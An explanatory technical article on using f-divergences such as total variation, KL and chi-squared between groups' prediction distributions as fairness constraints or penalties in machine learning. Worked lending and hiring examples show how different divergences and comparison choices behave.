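# f-Divergences between groups' prediction distributions as fairness constraints in machine learning

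## What does it mean to measure unfairness as a divergence between distributions?

A fairness constraint requires a model's predictions to depend little, or not at all, on a characteristic such as sex or race. Some of these constraints treat each group's predictions as a probability distribution and limit how much the distributions can differ. An f-divergence measures that difference. Statisticians and information theorists developed this class of measures in the 1960s, and it includes total variation, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the chi-squared divergence. Developers can compute an f-divergence between groups while training a model and reduce it, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

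### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender uses a model to give each loan applicant a score between 0 and 1 that estimates their chance of repaying. According to *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), the inputs usually include credit history, employment, income, address and housing status, and often age, gender and marital status. The lender then makes a yes-or-no decision by approving everyone who scores above a chosen threshold, say 0.6. A hiring model works the same way, but uses CVs to predict job performance.

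Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the lender approves 500 of the men and 400 of the women. Sex is the sensitive attribute, and people who share a value of it form a group. Each group has a group-conditional prediction distribution, which describes how the model's predictions are spread among its members. For decisions, this distribution has only two entries, 0.50 yes and 0.50 no for the men and 0.40 yes and 0.60 no for the women. For scores, it is a curve showing the share of the group at each score level, and many different curves lead to the same approval rate. The parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates, which is 0.10 here. With more than two groups, it is the largest difference between any two of them.

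### Why deleting the attribute does not help

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) consider hiding the applicant's sex from the model an ineffective remedy, because other features encode the same attribute. They call this approach "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV and a browsing history, both of which can reveal gender. An employer who removes gender and ethnicity from CVs still leaves the applicant's location, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) names as another proxy.

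Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, report a result by Calders and Verwer on predicting whether people in census records have a high or low income. About 30% of the men in the data have a high income and 11% of the women, a gap of 0.19. When Calders and Verwer trained naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with sex as an input, the gap in its predictions was 0.34. Without sex as an input, the gap was still 0.28, so removing it undid less than half of the increase. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the increase to classifiers' tendency to discard rare patterns, since women with high incomes were the rarest combination in the records.

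They also illustrate the mechanism with a simple example. Let X be an ordinary feature, and let the outcome Y and the sensitive attribute S each equal X plus independent noise. A model that predicts Y from X alone doesn't use S, but if both noises are small, Y and S are strongly correlated and the predictions track S almost perfectly.

Past decisions can contribute to the same effect. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that staff at St George's Hospital Medical School had for years rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which were more common among non-native speakers. A screening system built on those records associated race, birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after the applicants' English had improved.

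Removing the proxies as well is difficult. Practitioners often sort features into low, medium and high proxy strength, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) finds no clear way to set cut-offs that work for every group, and standard measures of association can miss a link that holds only for part of a group. A constraint on the predictions avoids the need to find proxies because it applies to the model's output, whichever features carried the group information. However, the developer must know each person's group to measure the difference between groups, at least in the training data, even if the finished model never takes group as an input.

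### Which equality?

Demographic parity requires the decision Ŷ to be statistically independent of the group A, which means Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Some authors call this condition "statistical parity" or "independence". For the lender above, the two probabilities differ by 0.10.

Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving creditworthy men and the same percentage of women, chosen at random. This may happen without ill will where the lender has little data on women. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay.

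Their alternative is equalized odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people with the same true label. People who would repay must have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and the same holds for people who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that applies this condition only to people with the positive label, those who would repay.

The same lender can fail one criterion and pass another. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women would repay. In both groups, the model approves 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would default. It therefore approves 375 + 125 = 500 men and 225 + 175 = 400 women. Equalized odds and therefore equal opportunity hold exactly, but the parity gap is still 0.10.

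Much of the disagreement over which criterion to use is about whether to trust the labels. Kamishima and colleagues observe that if a bank has been rejecting people it should have approved, its records are unfair, and the unfairness is hard to detect from the data alone. Equalized odds treats such labels as correct. Demographic parity does not use labels, which Say, Denis and Pinot (2025), in *Fairness Meets Privacy*, count as a practical advantage because anyone can check it on people whose outcomes are not yet known.

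Neither criterion depends on why a person got a given score. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, group and label. They prove that two situations which most people would judge differently can produce identical statistics. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that satisfies demographic parity by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a minority, to build a record that justifies refusing members of that minority later. A divergence that measures the distance from one of these criteria has the same limitation.

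### The f-divergence

All three criteria state that certain distributions coincide: those of the whole groups, or those of the people in each group who share a label. Real models rarely achieve that exactly, so the useful question is by how much they miss. Write P for the men's distribution and Q for the women's. The f-divergence between them is

D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible predictions x, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For continuous scores an integral replaces the sum.

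For every possible prediction x, the formula takes the ratio of its probabilities in the two groups, P(x)/Q(x), which is 1 when the prediction is equally common in both. It then applies f, which is zero at 1, to each ratio and averages the results with Q as the weights. Because f is convex, this average is at least f of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality). The average ratio is Σ Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = 1, so the divergence can never fall below f(1) = 0. Sason and Verdú (2015) add in *f-Divergence Inequalities* that if f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. For such an f, a divergence of zero between the two groups' decisions is therefore equivalent to demographic parity.

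The function f determines how much each departure of the ratio P/Q from 1 contributes to the divergence. The last column of this table gives the divergence for approval rates of 0.50 (P) and 0.40 (Q).

| Divergence | f(t) | What the sum becomes | Lender's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (TV) | half the absolute value of t − 1 | half the sum of absolute differences | 0.1000 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t ln t | Σ P ln(P/Q) | 0.0204 |
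| Reverse KL | −ln t | Σ Q ln(Q/P) | 0.0201 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | Σ (P − Q)²/Q | 0.0417 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | Σ (√P − √Q)² | 0.0101 |
| Jensen-Shannon | t ln t − (1 + t) ln((1 + t)/2) | KL from P to the midpoint of P and Q, plus KL from Q to the midpoint | 0.0101 |

The ratio of the two groups' probabilities is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 for "approve" and 0.50/0.60 ≈ 0.833 for "reject". Applying t ln t to these ratios gives 0.2789 and −0.1519. Weighting these values by the women's probabilities gives 0.40 × 0.2789 = 0.1116 and 0.60 × (−0.1519) = −0.0912, which sum to a KL divergence of 0.0204. The KL divergence is never negative, although individual terms in the sum can be.

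Total variation (TV) is the easiest to interpret because, for yes/no decisions, it always equals the parity gap. Here it is half of (0.10 + 0.10), or 0.10. With more possible outcomes, TV is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities over all sets of outcomes, so a small TV means that no set has a large difference. The other rows have no such simple interpretation, and a KL of 0.02 does not mean less unfairness than a TV of 0.10, because both describe the same lender.

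KL and chi-squared change when P and Q swap places, and reverse KL is KL after the swap. TV, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon are symmetric, according to *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026). *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) cites the proof that TV is the only f-divergence that is also a metric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The square roots of squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon are metrics too, but these square roots are not f-divergences.

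Papers use different constants in these definitions. Sason and Verdú omit the factor of one half from TV, so that it runs from 0 to 2, and note that the name "squared Hellinger distance" usually implies a factor of one half. The chi-squared function appears both as (t − 1)² and as t² − 1. Both give the same divergence, because they differ by 2(t − 1), and any multiple of t − 1 adds nothing to the sum, since the average ratio is 1.

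### A penalty or a limit

Training a model usually means adjusting its parameters to minimize the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the known outcomes. An f-divergence can be added to this process in two ways.

With a penalty, the developer minimises

loss + λ · D_f(P||Q),

where P and Q now depend on the model's parameters and λ is a weight of zero or more. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the groups' distributions move together. Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, use this form and add up the divergences over all pairs of groups when there are more than two.

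Under a fairness constraint, the developer minimises the loss subject to D_f(P||Q) ≤ η, where η is the most unfairness the developer will accept. Say and colleagues state demographic parity this way, with the parity gap as the measure of unfairness.

A made-up choice between two models shows the difference. Model 1 has a loss of 0.500 and a KL divergence of 0.0204 between the groups. Model 2 has a loss of 0.510 and a divergence of 0.002. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.5102 and 0.5110, so model 1 has the lower total. With λ = 1, they are 0.5204 and 0.5120, so model 2 does. A limit of η = 0.01 on the divergence excludes model 1 whatever its loss.

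A limit is easier to explain to a regulator, particularly for total variation (TV), where η = 0.05 means a gap of at most five percentage points. A penalty fits more directly into the gradient methods that train neural networks, but no value of λ corresponds to a fixed gap, so developers typically train with several weights and compare the results. For convex problems, each limit has a matching weight under mild conditions, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the match can fail.

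A model that gives everybody the same score is useless, but it has a divergence of zero under either form. The loss keeps training away from this solution, which is why developers need the two terms together and why papers in this field normally present results as a curve of accuracy against unfairness.

### How the idea reached fairness research

Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto independently introduced f-divergences in the 1960s, according to *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019). The class brought together quantities that had been developed separately in different fields, such as the chi-squared statistic and information theory's relative entropy (KL divergence).

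Fairness researchers first used particular f-divergences, not the family as a whole. Dwork and colleagues defined statistical parity "up to bias ε" as a total variation of at most ε between two groups' outcome distributions. Their paper argues that parity is not a sufficient standard and proposes that similar individuals should receive similar treatment.

A year later, Kamishima and colleagues added a divergence penalty with an adjustable weight to the training objective of logistic regression, a standard classifier. The penalty, called the "prejudice remover", is the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute. This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two and the product of their separate distributions, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

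By 2015 nearly every method had its own measure, which made comparison difficult. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences*, replaced the separate measures with one framework that limits any f-divergence to at most η, and proved a bound on the divergence for people outside the training sample. Like Kamishima and colleagues, they compare a joint distribution with the product of its marginals, but they put the product first, which changes the function f. For chi-squared, f is (t − 1)²/t instead of the usual (t − 1)².

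Two papers from 2023 adapted the idea to current training methods. Zhong and Tandon used a second neural network to estimate the divergence between groups. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, found a version that provably converges on mini-batches, the small random samples used for single training steps. Their algorithm was new, but Fukuchi and Sakuma's framework had covered TV, Hellinger and KL eight years earlier. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore went too far in believing that every divergence on their list except chi-squared was new to the fairness literature.

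Later work has extended this approach in several directions. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) applies KL divergence between groups to numerical predictions instead of yes/no decisions. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, extends the mutual-information penalty to many classes and to combinations of attributes. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) uses the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, which is not an f-divergence and which, in its experiments, gave a steadier trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the settings varied.

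## What does an f-divergence capture that a gap in averages or a correlation misses?

The simplest way to compare two groups is to subtract one group's average score from the other's. A related measure is the covariance between prediction and group, which is positive when one group tends to get higher predictions and negative when the other does. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) trained logistic regression with an upper limit on a covariance of this kind. Tighter limits made decisions fairer but less accurate.

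With two groups, the gap in averages, the covariance and the correlation carry the same information. If a share π of the people belongs to group A and the rest to group B, the covariance between the prediction and membership of A is π(1 − π) times the gap in averages. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations, so it is zero whenever the covariance is. All three compare the groups only by their average predictions.

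### Equal averages, unequal treatment

Suppose a hiring model gives each applicant one of three outcomes, which the employer codes as 0, 1 and 2.

| | Reject (0) | Interview (1) | Hire (2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ratio A/B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | |

Members of group B are twice as likely to be rejected and twice as likely to be hired on the spot, while most of group A goes to interview. The averages are equal, so the covariance with the group is exactly zero. The divergences are far from zero:

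- TV is half of (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2), or 0.4.
- KL(A||B) is 0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.6 ln 3 + 0.2 ln 0.5, or about 0.38.
- Chi-squared(A||B) is 0.04/0.4 + 0.16/0.2 + 0.04/0.4, or 1.0.

The zero covariance also depends on an arbitrary choice of codes. If the employer codes "hire" as 3, the averages become 1.2 and 1.4 and a gap appears, although every applicant gets the same decision. The divergences use only the probabilities, so they stay the same.

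The same thing happens with trained models. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on US census employment data, with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's average scores. The averages became almost the same, but the two score distributions still had visibly different shapes.

Two groups can have the same average score and very different approval rates. In their toy example, five people in one group score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and six people in the other group all score 0.5, so both groups average 0.5. If the model approves everyone at 0.5 or above, it approves one in five of the first group and all of the second, a parity gap of 0.8. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020) show in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that this is a general weakness of simplified constraints, since a model can satisfy many of them and still be "surprisingly unfair".

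### Why zero divergence means independence

Jensen's inequality shows that an f-divergence is never negative. If f is also strictly convex at 1, the divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ. The ratios P(x)/Q(x) average 1 under Q, so any difference puts some of them above 1 and others below it, and strict convexity makes the average of f over these ratios greater than f(1) = 0. A divergence of zero therefore means that prediction and group are independent.

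If f doesn't meet this condition, the divergence can be zero even when the groups differ. Sason and Verdú's list includes the "hockey-stick" divergence, named after the shape of its graph. One version has f(t) = max(t − 1.5, 0), which is convex and zero at 1, but also zero everywhere else below 1.5. For the lender who approves 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio of men's to women's rates is 1.25 for approvals and 0.833 for rejections, so this divergence is zero despite the ten-point gap. A developer might want that tolerance.

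Baharlouei and colleagues' version of the result requires f to be strictly convex in a neighbourhood of 1, which is a stronger condition than necessary. TV is on their list of divergences but doesn't meet this condition, because its f is a straight line on each side of 1. Their conclusion still holds for TV because the kink at 1 is enough, by the definition in Makur and Zheng (2015), *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*.

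### Later processing cannot widen the difference

A model's predictions are usually processed further. A lender, for example, turns scores into decisions or sorts them into bands for different interest rates. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same rule, possibly a random one, to every prediction cannot increase the f-divergence between the groups. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains this in terms of evidence, in that transforming data can only reduce the ability to tell two distributions apart.

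To see why, suppose the employer in the hiring example merges "interview" and "hire" into a single outcome, "invite". Group A's probability of an invitation is 0.8 and group B's is 0.6, a ratio of 1.33. This is the average of the old ratios, 3 and 0.5, weighted by group B's probabilities for the two outcomes. Because f is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values, so the merged outcome contributes no more to the sum than the two separate ones did. Here TV falls from 0.4 to 0.2, KL from 0.38 to 0.09 and chi-squared from 1.0 to 0.17.

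Merging "reject" and "hire" instead leaves the divergence unchanged, because both have a ratio of 0.5. Makur and Zheng give the general rule that the divergence stays the same exactly when the processed prediction keeps all the information that distinguishes the groups.

A gap in averages, by contrast, can grow when predictions are processed further. In the hiring example, it rises from zero to 0.2 after the merger into "invite". A developer who checked only the averages would have approved the model, and this routine later step would then have produced the disparity.

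If the TV between the two groups' score distributions is 0.05, no threshold, banding scheme or lottery based on the score can produce a parity gap above five percentage points, so the developer doesn't need to know which rule the lender will choose. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) applies the same idea to the internal numbers that a model computes from a person's features and passes on to other models. It bounds the parity gap of any decision made from those numbers by how accurately anyone could guess the group from them. The best possible guesser's average error over the two groups is (1 − TV)/2, so the bound is another way of writing TV. In the hiring example, the best strategy is to guess A for everyone sent to interview and B for everyone else. It is wrong for 40% of group A and 20% of group B, an average of 30%, which matches a TV of 0.4.

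The guarantee covers only rules that use the prediction and nothing else related to the group. A loan officer who considers the applicant's address along with the score, or who applies a different threshold to each sex, can bring back the entire gap.

### Mixing models and pooling branches

An f-divergence is also jointly convex. If P1 and Q1 are the two groups' distributions under one model, and P2 and Q2 under another, then for any weight α between 0 and 1

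D_f(αP1 + (1 − α)P2 || αQ1 + (1 − α)Q2) ≤ αD_f(P1||Q1) + (1 − α)D_f(P2||Q2).

This follows from the data-processing inequality. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to decide which model judges each applicant. If the lender records which model it used, the divergence between the groups is the weighted average on the right. Discarding that record is a form of processing, so it cannot increase the divergence.

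Randomising between models gives a divergence no greater than the average of their divergences. Zhong and Tandon use this for the parity gap. If one model has an accuracy of 0.80 with a gap of 0.10 and another has 0.76 with a gap of 0.02, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an accuracy of 0.78 with a gap of at most 0.06. The gap can be much smaller than the bound. If one model approves 50% of men and 40% of women, and the other does the reverse, the coin gives both groups a 45% approval rate. Overall parity is then exact, although every applicant is still assessed by a model that favours one sex.

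Joint convexity requires the same weights for both groups, which is easy to miss when pooling data. For example, a bank might have two branches, one that approves 60% of both men and women and one that approves 20% of both. If 80% of the men apply at the first branch and 80% of the women at the second, the bank as a whole approves 52% of men and 28% of women, so the divergence is positive for the bank even though it is zero at each branch.

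Zhong and Tandon also cite convexity as a reason why f-divergences suit gradient-based training. An f-divergence is convex in the two distributions it compares, so if a developer directly chooses an approval probability for each type of applicant, the choices that satisfy D_f ≤ η form a convex set. Standard solvers can then find the best choice if the loss is also convex. But training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the divergence's convexity does not guarantee where training will end.

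### With two approval rates, is anything new captured?

A sceptic can reply that the hiring example was rigged by its third outcome. Most fairness research concerns yes/no decisions and two groups. There, each group's distribution is fixed by a single number, its approval rate. Call the rates p and q. TV is then |p − q|, the parity gap itself, and every other f-divergence is

q · f(p/q) + (1 − q) · f((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

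which contains nothing except p and q. The covariance is π(1 − π)(p − q), so it is zero in the same cases. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) makes this point about covariance: when both variables are binary, zero covariance does imply independence.

The sceptic is right that, for hard decisions and two groups, no f-divergence detects a disparity that the parity gap misses. An f-divergence penalty can even miss a disparity that the parity gap detects. Baharlouei and colleagues make their penalty differentiable by computing each group's share of "yes" as the average of the model's probabilities for "yes". With two groups and a yes/no outcome, the penalty therefore depends only on two average scores, whichever f the developer picks. In the toy example above, both averages are 0.5, so the penalty would be zero even though a threshold of 0.5 produces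 a gap of 0.8. The penalty would be accurate only if the lender made each decision at random, using the model's probability of "yes".

In this case, the remaining advantage of an f-divergence is smoothness. The slope of |p − q| stays the same size however small the gap and flips sign at zero, so training steps of a fixed size tend to jump back and forth across parity. Makur and Zheng show that if f has a positive second derivative at 1, the divergence behaves like a multiple of chi-squared close to equality, and so shrinks with the square of the difference. If the lender cuts the men's approval rate from 50% to 45%, the gap halves but KL falls from 0.0204 to 0.0051, about a quarter. This makes training gentler near parity. But the squared gap, (p − q)², has the same property and is simpler, so smoothness is more a reason to avoid the raw gap than a reason to use an f-divergence.

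The case for f-divergences is stronger when there are more than two rates to compare. With several groups, covariance can miss a disparity even in yes/no decisions. Suppose three groups of equal size, coded 0, 1 and 2, have approval rates of 40%, 60% and 40%. The covariance between decision and code is zero, but the parity gap, the largest difference between any two groups' rates, is 0.20. An f-divergence would also detect the disparity, so here it improves on covariance but adds little to the parity gap.

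With several outcomes, one can compare the groups' rates for each outcome separately, which gives gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 in the hiring example. The gaps are all zero exactly when the distributions match, and half their sum is TV. An f-divergence combines the differences into one number that training can reduce, though it detects no difference that the full list of gaps would miss. It also doesn't require numeric codes for the outcomes, which matters when they have no natural order, as with assignment to one of several departments.

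The case for an f-divergence is strongest when a model outputs scores, because each threshold can give a different gap between groups. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) points out that parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at another, whereas independence of score and group gives parity at every threshold. Han and colleagues give an example with two people in each group. The first group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and the second has 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, the model approves one person from each group. At 0.6, it approves nobody from the first group and one person from the second, a gap of 0.5 (their paper prints 0.67).

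Thresholds change in practice. Han and colleagues mention colleges, whose numbers of places and applicants vary from year to year. They also mention doctors who adjust the threshold for a diagnosis to the patient's family history, but that example is weaker. Family history is extra information, and if it differs between the groups, equal score distributions no longer guarantee equal rates of diagnosis.

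The same argument applies to regression, where the prediction is a number such as an insurance premium. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that equal averages are enough for demographic parity in yes/no classification, but that in regression two groups can have the same average and different distributions.

Han and colleagues propose two measures instead, one of which is the area between the groups' density curves. This area is twice the TV between the groups' score distributions, so it is an f-divergence up to a constant. When they re-evaluated existing fair models with their measures, they found a sharper conflict between fairness and accuracy than earlier results had suggested. The models had looked successful partly because they were evaluated only on averages or at a single threshold. However, a lender who will only ever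 use one threshold gives up accuracy under the stricter measure to equalise parts of the score distribution that never affect a decision.

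## Which distributions should be compared?

An f-divergence compares two distributions, and a developer has to decide which two to compare before choosing f. The distributions can come from average scores, all the scores or the final decisions. Each group can be compared with another group or with the whole population. The comparison can cover everyone or only people with the same true label, and it can use the model's predictions or the internal numbers used to compute them. The same model can have a total variation (TV) of 0 under one of these choices and 1, the maximum, under another.

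### Average scores, all scores or decisions

Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.95 and the other half 0.15. Both groups average 0.55, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of A and only half of B.

Comparing averages treats each group's average score as its probability of a "yes". Both groups then have a 0.55 probability of "yes", so the total variation distance (TV) is 0. For the decisions, one group always gets a "yes" and the other gets one half the time, so TV is 0.5. For the scores, TV is 1 because no member of A has the same score as any member of B.

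The average scores don't show the disparity because gaps in opposite directions cancel. At any threshold between 0.15 and 0.55, A's acceptance rate is 50 points higher than B's, and between 0.55 and 0.95 it is 50 points lower. Han and colleagues prove that the gap in average scores is at most the parity gap averaged over all thresholds. In this example, the gap in average scores is 0 and the averaged parity gap is 0.40.

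By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the full score distributions is at least as large as the other two, since thresholding a score and drawing a random decision from it are both ways of processing it. No such inequality holds between the divergence of the averages and that of the thresholded decisions, and the averages can also differ when the decisions do not. If everyone in A scores 0.6 and everyone in B scores 0.9, the TV between the averages is 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts everyone.

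f-FERM, the method of Baharlouei and colleagues, has this mismatch, because its penalty averages probabilities while the finished model predicts the most probable label. Their proof of convergence therefore concerns the averaged probabilities and leaves open how large the gap between the decisions will be. They have to check that gap separately, by measuring it on trained models.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the difference between the true parity gap and its smooth substitute the "surrogate-fairness gap". They subtract each person's smooth value from the decision (1 or 0) it replaces, average the results within each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's. In the example, everyone in A contributes 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Half of B contributes 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the other half 0 − 0.15 = −0.15, so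 B's average is −0.05. The difference is 0.45 − (−0.05) = 0.50, which is the entire parity gap.

One of their remedies is to make the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a raw score into a probability, follow the yes/no step more closely. For example, multiplying the raw scores by 10 before applying the sigmoid moves A's 0.55 to 0.88 and B's two values to almost 1 and almost 0. The averages become 0.88 and 0.50, a gap of 0.38 that a penalty on the averages can now reduce. But a steep curve is nearly flat at most people's scores, so training gets little signal about how to move them.

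Comparing raw scores without any such curve causes more trouble, because a few people far from the threshold can dominate a group's average. In *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) penalise differences between groups' average raw scores and warn that reducing the penalty need not reduce the parity gap. In logistic regression, the raw score for a probability p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The average log-odds in the example is 0.20 for group A and 0.60 for group B, so the penalty would push B's scores down relative to A's, although the model already accepts only half of B.

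Even so, the approach worked on Adult, a standard dataset of US census incomes. As Shi and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 2, the parity gap between men and women in the thresholded decisions fell by 41%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points for logistic regression and 0.9 for a support-vector machine. Averages can work as a substitute in practice, but a developer who uses them still has to measure the parity gap in the decisions.

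Equal score distributions across groups give demographic parity at every threshold, which a lender needs when it sets each applicant's interest rate from the score. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) extends the idea by requiring equalized odds at every threshold.

A penalty on the full score distributions is harder to compute, since it needs an estimate of each group's whole curve, and some curves, like B's, have two peaks. A mixture of several bell curves can approximate such a shape. The KL divergence between two mixtures has no exact formula, but the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence does, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* lists this among the divergence's advantages.

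### Group against group, or each group against everyone

Zhong and Tandon compare the groups' prediction distributions with each other. Baharlouei and colleagues, like Kamishima and colleagues before them, compare the joint distribution of prediction and group with the product of the two marginal distributions. This amounts to comparing each group's prediction distribution with that of the whole population.

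To see why, let π_k be group k's share of the population, P_k its distribution of predictions, and M = Σ π_k P_k the distribution for everyone. The probability that a random person belongs to group k and receives prediction j is π_k P_k(j). If prediction and group were independent, it would be π_k M(j). The divergence between the two is

Σ_k Σ_j π_k M(j) · f(π_k P_k(j) / (π_k M(j))) = Σ_k π_k D_f(P_k||M).

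The sum weights each group's divergence from the overall prediction distribution by the group's share π_k, because π_k cancels inside f but remains outside it. With KL divergence, this sum is the mutual information between prediction and group.

If f is strictly convex at 1, the pairwise and whole-population versions are both zero exactly when all groups have the same distribution. Otherwise, they can differ greatly. Suppose a model accepts 10% of one group and 50% of another. If the groups are equal in size, the overall rate is 30%, and each group's chi-squared divergence from the whole is 0.2²/0.3 + 0.2²/0.7 = 0.190, so the weighted sum is also 0.190. If the low-rate group makes up only 1% of people, the overall rate is 49.6%. That group's chi-squared divergence from the whole is 0.627, but its weight is only 0.01. The majority's distribution is almost the same as the whole population's,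 so it adds very little, and the weighted sum is 0.0063.

| Divergence | Low-rate group against the other, any sizes | Each against the whole, equal sizes | Each against the whole, low-rate group 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.0079 |
| KL | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.0036 |
| Chi-squared | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.0063 |

The same limit on TV allows different parity gaps depending on which distributions are compared. Between two groups, TV equals the parity gap, so a limit of 0.01 allows a gap of at most one percentage point. When the groups are compared with the whole population, TV is 2π(1 − π) times the gap, where π is either group's share. In the last column, this TV is 0.0079, so the model meets the 0.01 limit with a gap of 40 percentage points.

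Weighting each group's divergence by its size disadvantages small groups less under a penalty than under a limit, because the loss is also an average over people. A 1% group's errors make up roughly 1% of the loss, and its divergence also has a weight of 1%, so the balance between the two doesn't depend on the group's size. This holds only if the model can change the small group's predictions without changing the majority's. If everyone's predictions depend on the same parameters, an adjustment that helps the 1% can make predictions worse for the 99%, and the small group's low weight then puts it at a disadvantage.

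The defence fails altogether for Shi and colleagues' penalty, which weights each group's squared difference from the overall average by the square of the group's share of the population. If one of two groups shrinks from half of the population to 1%, and the difference between their average scores stays the same, the penalty falls by a factor of about 640, while the group's share falls by a factor of only 50.

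*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) criticises a related measure, which multiplies each group's unfairness by its share of the population and takes the largest result. It argues that a limit on this measure is hard for a decision-maker to interpret and can lead to discrimination against small groups. In its example with 991 groups, the unfairness facing 99% of the population rises about a hundredfold but the measure doesn't change, because relatively large groups determine the maximum. A sum over groups, as in f-FERM, would rise in that example, but the objection about small groups also applies to it.

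Comparing each group with the whole population does have practical advantages. For K groups it takes K divergences, while comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2. Four groups make 6 pairs, but 991 groups make 490,545, and Zhong and Tandon's algorithm updates its divergence estimate for every pair in each round of training. Monnier and colleagues give this growth in the number of pairs as a reason for using mutual information when they combine several attributes. KL(group||population) is also always finite, because any prediction that occurs in a group occurs in the population too, whereas the KL between two groups can be infinite. In the earlier example, where the model accepts all of A and half of B, KL(B||A) is infinite because B has rejections and A has none.

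Very small groups are also a problem for the pairwise version, because a few people determine the result. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019), which studies how often a model ranks the better of two candidates first, warns that constraints on every pair of groups may be too fine-grained, because there may be too little data for statistical significance or no model may satisfy them all. The paper proposes a looser criterion that averages each group's results over the other groups.

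A developer who wants to make only K comparisons but avoid the effect of group size can give every group a weight of 1/K in both the sum and M. Chi-squared in the example is then 0.190 regardless of group sizes. Estimates for the smallest group remain noisy, and they now have as much influence as those for the largest.

### Everyone, or people with the same label

Demographic parity does not depend on who is qualified, so it permits the careless selection that Hardt and colleagues object to. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women would repay a loan. The lender approves 400 men who would all repay and 400 women chosen at random. Both approval rates are 40%, so every f-divergence between the groups' decision distributions is zero, but about 280 of the approved women would default.

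Comparing only people with the same label reveals the difference. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women, which gives a TV of 0.40 and a KL of 0.33. Among those who would default, it approves none of the men and 40% of the women, so TV is again 0.40.

Any f-divergence penalty can be used for equal opportunity or equalized odds. Equal opportunity needs one divergence, computed only from people with the positive label, and equalized odds needs one for each label. Monnier and colleagues weight the two labels separately, so a developer can penalize unequal rejection of good applicants more than unequal approval of bad ones. Zhong and Tandon define equalized odds for both labels, but their training penalty uses only people with the positive label, so it enforces equal opportunity. Suppose a model approves 80% of good applicants in both groups, but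 10% of bad applicants in one group and 40% in the other. Zhong and Tandon's penalty would be zero, although the model violates equalized odds because its approval rates for bad applicants differ by 30 percentage points.

Conditioning on the label doesn't remove the parity gap. Under equalized odds, the lender approves in every group the same share t of people who would repay and the same share u of people who would default. A group in which a share r would repay therefore has an approval rate of u + r(t − u), and the parity gap between two groups is (t − u) times the difference in their repayment rates. With repayment rates of 50% and 30%, the earlier model that met equalized odds has t − u = 0.5, so its gap is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A perfect model has t = 1 and u = 0, so its gap equals the difference in repayment rates, 0.20.

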